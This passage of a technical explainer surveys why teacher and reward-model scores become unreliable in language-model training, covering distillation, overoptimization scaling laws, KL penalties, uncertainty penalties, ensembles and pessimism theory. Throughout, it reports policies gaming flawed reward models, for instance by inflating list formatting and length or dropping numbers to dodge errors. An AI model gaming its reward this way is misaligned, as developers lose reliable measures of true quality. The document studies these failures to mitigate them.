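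4. The student trains on those scores without the list, because it won't have one in use.

Three-quarters of the way through the ending, the teacher could reach the right answer 67% of the time, compared with 14% on the original text. The list increased the difference in score between a correction and a continuation of the error from 0.24 to 1.47 per token, in the correction's favor. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 50.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation to 54.7% for one student, and from 34.8% to 38.9% for a smaller one.

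Other methods avoid the states where the teacher is unreliable. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) starts the student from openings that the teacher wrote, which raised one student's AIME score from 28.3% to 36.7%. But the student then gets less practice in states it reached itself, and that practice was the original reason for training on its own text. In search and question-answering tasks, where the teachers stayed reliable on the student's text, ordinary on-policy distillation already performed well.

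Liu and colleagues add a reward for tokens after which the teacher is more confident about what comes next. The added reward raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score on six mathematics and coding tests by 2.6 points, and its score on one test with answers of up to 39,000 tokens by 4.9 points. But a teacher can also be confident about worthless text, such as the repeated phrases described in *MiniLLM*.

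### A model as its own teacher

The teacher can be the same model as the student instead of a larger one. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) describes this approach, called self-distillation. The model gets only the problem when it acts as the student, but it also gets extra information, typically a verified solution, when it acts as the teacher. Each token's score reflects how much more likely the token becomes when the model has the solution.

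Extra information can make the teacher's scores misleading in a new way. On the AIME problem whose answer is 117, a teacher that sees the solution might give "117" a probability of 0.9 when the student, halfway through its reasoning, gives it 0.02. The reward for writing "117" there is log(0.9/0.02), or about 3.8, even though the student's reasoning does not yet support that answer. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, calls the general problem an imitation gap. It reports that extra information lowered accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms for models that reason at length before answering, but helped models trained to follow instructions.

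A variant of CriticOPD points to the same danger. When the student and teacher saw the correct answer but no list of errors, average accuracy fell to 48.7%, lower than with ordinary on-policy distillation. The researchers suggest that the student learned to state answers instead of deriving them. But in a separate comparison, letting only a larger teacher see the answer gave gains of 0.9 and 1.8 points.

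A small student model can be a better teacher for itself than a larger model. Armandpour and colleagues found that for a 0.6-billion-parameter student, scores from the same model, when shown a correct solution, were two to three times as well aligned with success as scores from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, an 8-billion-parameter teacher was slightly better than the student's own model on BoolQ but not on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They suggest that a very small model can't use reasoning too different from its own.

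Even a teacher that knows the solution can be misled by the student's mistakes. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that such a teacher became markedly less able to finish incorrect answers as they got longer. Its method scores the whole answer when the student succeeds but only the early part when it fails. *OPD-Aha* (2026), a study of questions about images, found that a teacher with extra information favoured the correct answer after a short faulty opening but stopped favouring it as the faulty text grew longer.

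## Lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain

Like teacher models, reward models fitted to human comparisons are less reliable on unfamiliar text, and developers can't collect new judgments for every strange answer that training produces. They can instead lower the estimated reward in proportion to how uncertain it is, which is called pessimism. The Lavaland planner and STDR's detectors took a similar approach. Research on language models has measured the problem and several remedies in more detail.

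### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy optimises a flawed reward model for too long. Having people judge every version of the policy would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's 100,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

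They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. Picking the best of n answers gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. This is about 0.6 for four answers and 5.9 for 1,000. Two curves fitted the gold score:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how much the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gain would peak at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 answers, and return to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. The researchers chose the curve's form using results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

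In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the size of the proxy, but β was smaller for larger proxies, so the gold score peaked higher and later when the proxy was larger. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were little better than chance. Larger policies gained less, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same distance as those of smaller policies.

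Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn to reward length even past the point where it helps. Their formula also predicts that the final gold score rises by βd log k if developers split the training into k rounds and fit a new reward model to fresh comparisons before each round, assuming that α and β stay the same throughout.

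These models are small by current standards, but later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard.

The 2022 study found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They also proved an upper limit for a simplified model:

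gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the maximum KL divergence allowed between the policy and the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore makes only about 0.7 more KL divergence useful. When p is 1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by 37%.

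The proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about similar ones. A neural network, however, does generalise to similar answers. A plain logarithm fitted some of the measurements almost as well. The experiments selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy, so the rule still needs to be tested in reinforcement learning.

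### Staying close to the starting model

If the gold score falls when the policy moves too far, the obvious remedy is to penalise distance. Developers commonly subtract η log(π/π₀) from the reward of an answer, where π is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, π₀ is the starting policy's probability, and η is the weight of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's answers, this is η times the KL divergence. The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

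π₀ × exp(r̂/η)

The ordinary and rare states in the earlier example can be treated as two kinds of answer. Rare answers make up 0.1% of the starting policy's output, and the reward model gives them 5 instead of their true reward of 0. Ordinary answers correctly get 1. With η at 1, the share of rare answers rises to about 5%, and the average true reward falls from almost 1 to 0.95. With η at 0.5, the share rises to 75% and the average true reward falls to 0.25. The penalty limits this loss, but it would hold back a rare answer just as much if its true reward were 5.

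Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At the same distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also note that distance is a crude measure of risk. Changes that don't affect quality can increase the KL divergence, while a small, well-aimed change can alter the policy's behaviour substantially.

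### Penalising unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise an answer for being unfamiliar, even if the policy as a whole has not changed. They apply the method to best-of-N selection, which needs no further training of the language model.

When the reward model processes an answer, one of its intermediate layers produces a list of numbers, T. A small second network, the predictor, produces its own list, P, and learns to make it match T. The researchers trained the predictor on answers that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the language model in their tests, had written to the training problems of GSM8K, the set of primary-school math problems. The predictor becomes accurate on answers of this kind and makes larger errors on others. The adjusted reward is

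r̂ − λ‖P − T‖²

where λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that λ is 1, answer A has a reward of 2.0 and a squared error of 1.5, and answer B has a reward of 1.2 and a squared error of 0.2. The reward model alone picks A, but the adjusted rewards are 0.5 and 1.0, so caution picks B. Training the predictor requires problems but no labels that say which answers are right.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on two harder sets that the predictor had not trained on. In each cell, the first figure is the best accuracy at any N up to 512, and the second is the accuracy at N = 512.

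| Basis for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On the familiar problems, caution's accuracy was 9.6 percentage points higher than the reward model's at 512 answers. Yu and colleagues also report relative improvements of 4.2% and 15.5%, both based on caution's best accuracy at any N. Caution greatly reduced the decline in accuracy at large N but didn't remove it.

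On the unfamiliar problems, ignoring the reward model worked better than using it. On BigBench-Hard, which includes subjects other than mathematics, the reward model picked a correct answer from 512 candidates only 1.7% of the time. Using the penalty alone, which selects the most typical answer according to the predictor, gave a correct answer far more often.

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a laundry problem first among 1,000 answers. The solution also lacked the required format for the final number. Caution moved it down to 996th place. On another problem, caution raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. Some of the gain may therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

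The full-sized predictors matched the reward model's numbers more closely than the lightweight ones but led to slightly lower accuracy. They generalised so well that their errors were small even on unfamiliar answers, which made those errors a weaker signal of uncertainty.

The predictor learns what is typical of the language model's answers, which may differ from the comparisons used to train the reward model. Mistakes that the language model makes constantly therefore get little penalty. The penalty also lowers the reward for correct solutions that use a method the language model rarely uses. A larger λ gives more protection against the reward model's errors but loses more of these correct solutions.

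### The same error as a bonus

Lowering the reward where the reward model is uncertain is the opposite of an older technique, which encourages exploration by adding a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave an agent such a bonus at every step. A fixed network with random weights converts each observation into a list of numbers, and a predictor trained on the agent's experience learns to reproduce that list. The bonus is the prediction error, which is large in new states.

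This turns a sparse reward into a dense one without any description of the task. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and it found more than half of the rooms with the bonus as its only reward. The bonus is safe to offer in unfamiliar states because the agent can visit them and learn their value. As it visits a state more often, the predictor improves and the bonus fades. A developer who uses a fixed reward model to pick among finished answers gets no such correction, so caution keeps its predictor fixed and continues to penalize unfamiliar answers.

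However, prediction error can be large for reasons other than novelty. Burda and colleagues list randomness, missing information and poor training of the predictor. Randomness causes the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent that earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict the next image can collect endless reward from a television showing static. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

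Random network distillation was meant to avoid the problem because its target is a deterministic function of the current image, which a predictor could in principle learn perfectly. But every image of static is new, so the predictor's error may never become small. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), agents could watch a television showing white noise at any time, and the method gave its largest bonuses for watching it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) found that a noisy television reduced the success rate of agents using the method by about 11%, and that these agents spent two to four times as long in the room with the television as agents using a rival method.

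Subtracting the reward model's uncertainty from the reward, instead of adding it, steers the policy away from noise. Developers usually want this for text, since random characters rarely make a good answer.

But reversing the sign was not enough to make the 2018 method work for text. When Yu and colleagues replaced the reward model's internal features with those of a random network, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 answers never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test. The reward model's features are evidently more useful for identifying which differences between answers matter.

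### Several reward models at once

Ensembles of reward models, like those that guided the plant-watering robot, measure uncertainty by how much the models disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five models: the average, the lowest, and the average minus λ times the variance.

Suppose four reward models give an answer a score of 2 and a fifth gives it −3. The average is 1, the lowest score is −3, and the variance is 4, so subtracting λ times the variance from the average gives −1 when λ is 0.5. If all five models give another answer 0.8, all three methods give it 0.8. The disputed answer therefore ranks higher under the average but lower under the two cautious methods.

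Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three methods come from one formula:

adjusted reward = −η log(average of exp(−r/η))

The average is over the models' scores r. The formula gives roughly the mean when η is very large and roughly the lowest score when η is close to zero. In the example, it gives 0.78 with η at 10, −1.42 with η at 1, and −2.84 with η at 0.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2η. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty for η, so that the developer has one less number to tune. But with five models, the estimate of the variance has a typical error of about 71%.

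Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a setup like that of the 2022 study, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n selection, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, or about 75% when a quarter of the comparisons were labelled wrongly. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to it when labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

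Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after using real preference data. They trained 25 reward models of each size for each task. The models had almost identical accuracy on held-out data, but they disagreed much more about the answers of a policy that had optimised one of them. Models disagreed most when they had been pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial training on general text), while models that shared pretraining tended to overrate the same answers.

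This affected how well ensembles worked. On Reddit posts, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Five models with shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. However, separate pretraining takes a lot of computation. Even ordinary ensembles need more memory and computation than a single model, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looked for a way to estimate uncertainty with only one reward model.

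Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some errors, and combining them in an ensemble did not correct those errors. When an assistant was trained, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although it was about 8% among both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer chances for error.

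Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where the models may all extrapolate in the same direction. Ensembles are therefore least reliable in the most unfamiliar states. Caution's predictor measures unfamiliarity more directly, so it could in principle penalise an odd answer that every reward model scores highly.

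### Reward models that keep their language ability

Developers can also try to reduce the reward model's errors. A reward model usually starts as a language model with a new final layer that outputs a score. This layer begins with random weights, and training it can distort what the network has already learned about language. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore kept the original output layer as well, and trained the network to remain able to write the preferred answers while it learned to score answers.

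The table gives the accuracy of 2-billion-parameter reward models trained on 40,000 comparisons. The last two columns are for data from other sources.

| Reward model | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| Trained to keep its language ability | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The gains were larger on data from other sources than on familiar data. With 400,000 comparisons, the new method still raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 73.4% to 79.8%, but the ensemble was slightly better on MT-Bench.

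A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy, as we saw with the robot that fed patients, so Yang and colleagues also optimised against their reward models. In best-of-n selection with 7-billion-parameter reward models, the average gold score reached 1.5 with the new method and 0.5 with the ordinary one. In reinforcement learning, the gold score soon fell with the ordinary model but kept rising with the new one.

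Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The trained model still defines an implicit reward, η log(π/π₀), where π is the probability it gives an answer and π₀ is the probability the original model gives it. Since the log probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, this also yields a score for each token, similar to the rewards in on-policy distillation.

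*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared this implicit reward with ordinary reward models on whole answers. On familiar data, each was more accurate about half the time. On data with new prompts, new kinds of answers or both, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons. The implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most, apparently compared with the ordinary model's.

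Small differences in accuracy can matter when the reward guides further training. Lin and colleagues ran two more rounds of DPO, using either an ordinary reward model or the implicit reward to label new answers. The model's win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

### Why pessimism can work, and what it needs

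There is a theoretical argument for pessimism when no new data are available, and it covers rewards for single steps as well as whole answers. Suppose the developer knows an uncertainty Γ(s) for each state that is at least as large as the reward error, so |e(s)| ≤ Γ(s). Training then maximises r̂(s) − Γ(s) instead of r̂(s). Call the resulting policy the cautious policy, and compare it with the best policy, which has the highest true return:

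true return of the cautious policy
≥ its adjusted return
≥ adjusted return of the best policy
≥ true return of the best policy − 2T Σₛ d*(s) Γ(s)

Here T is the number of steps, and d*(s) is the share of time the best policy spends in state s. The first line is at least the second because the adjusted reward never exceeds the true one. The next step holds because the cautious policy has the highest adjusted return. The last step holds because the adjusted reward is at most 2Γ(s) below the true reward.

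The possible loss therefore depends only on the uncertainty in states that the best policy visits, whereas the return gap derived earlier depended on the states that the trained policy visits. In the two-state example, a penalty of 5 in the rare states lowers their predicted reward from 5 to 0, so the policy stays in the ordinary states. The large uncertainty in the rare states adds nothing to the possible loss, because the best policy never enters them.

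This is the coverage condition for pessimism, which requires the data to cover what the best policy does, but not everything a policy could do. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives a more precise version, in which a state's contribution to the loss is proportional to d*(s)/√μ(s), where d*(s) is how often the best policy visits the state and μ(s) is the state's share of the data. If the best policy visits two states equally often, and one has a hundredth as much data as the other, that state contributes ten times as much to the loss.

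*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) extends the argument to agents that must also learn from fixed data how their actions change the state. Its algorithm subtracts a penalty at each step, the same kind of term that exploration methods add. For rewards learned from human comparisons, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that the reward that best fits the data can lead to a bad policy, while a pessimistic estimate from the same data leads to a nearly optimal one if coverage is good enough.

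The argument holds only if Γ exceeds the error. Neither ensemble disagreement nor predictor error guarantees this for large neural networks, and in the case of the list-writing assistant, the disagreement was too small. Yu and colleagues prove that caution improves on plain best-of-N selection, but only for a simplified linear model. Caution may also lose much reward when the best answer is of a kind the data barely contain, because Γ is then large where the best policy goes and the guarantee allows a large loss.

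Most of the experiments with language models scored whole answers, so their numbers don't transfer directly to dense rewards. A policy trained on step scores can still drift into unfamiliar text, and an ensemble or a predictor can still flag that text. But the curves would have to be refitted and the best penalty weights found again, and a predictor trained on complete answers might flag every unfinished answer as unfamiliar.

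Penalties on steps also add up. A penalty of 0.1 per step takes 1 point from a ten-step solution and 3 from a thirty-step one, which favours short solutions even if the extra steps are sound. If the errors at different steps are independent, the uncertainty of the total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the penalty for thirty steps should be about 0.55. If all the errors have the same cause, such as the reward model overrating a certain phrase, the full 3 points may be right. A developer who adds up step penalties is in effect assuming that the errors share a cause. The Lavaland planner's use of the worst reward at each step implies much the same assumption.
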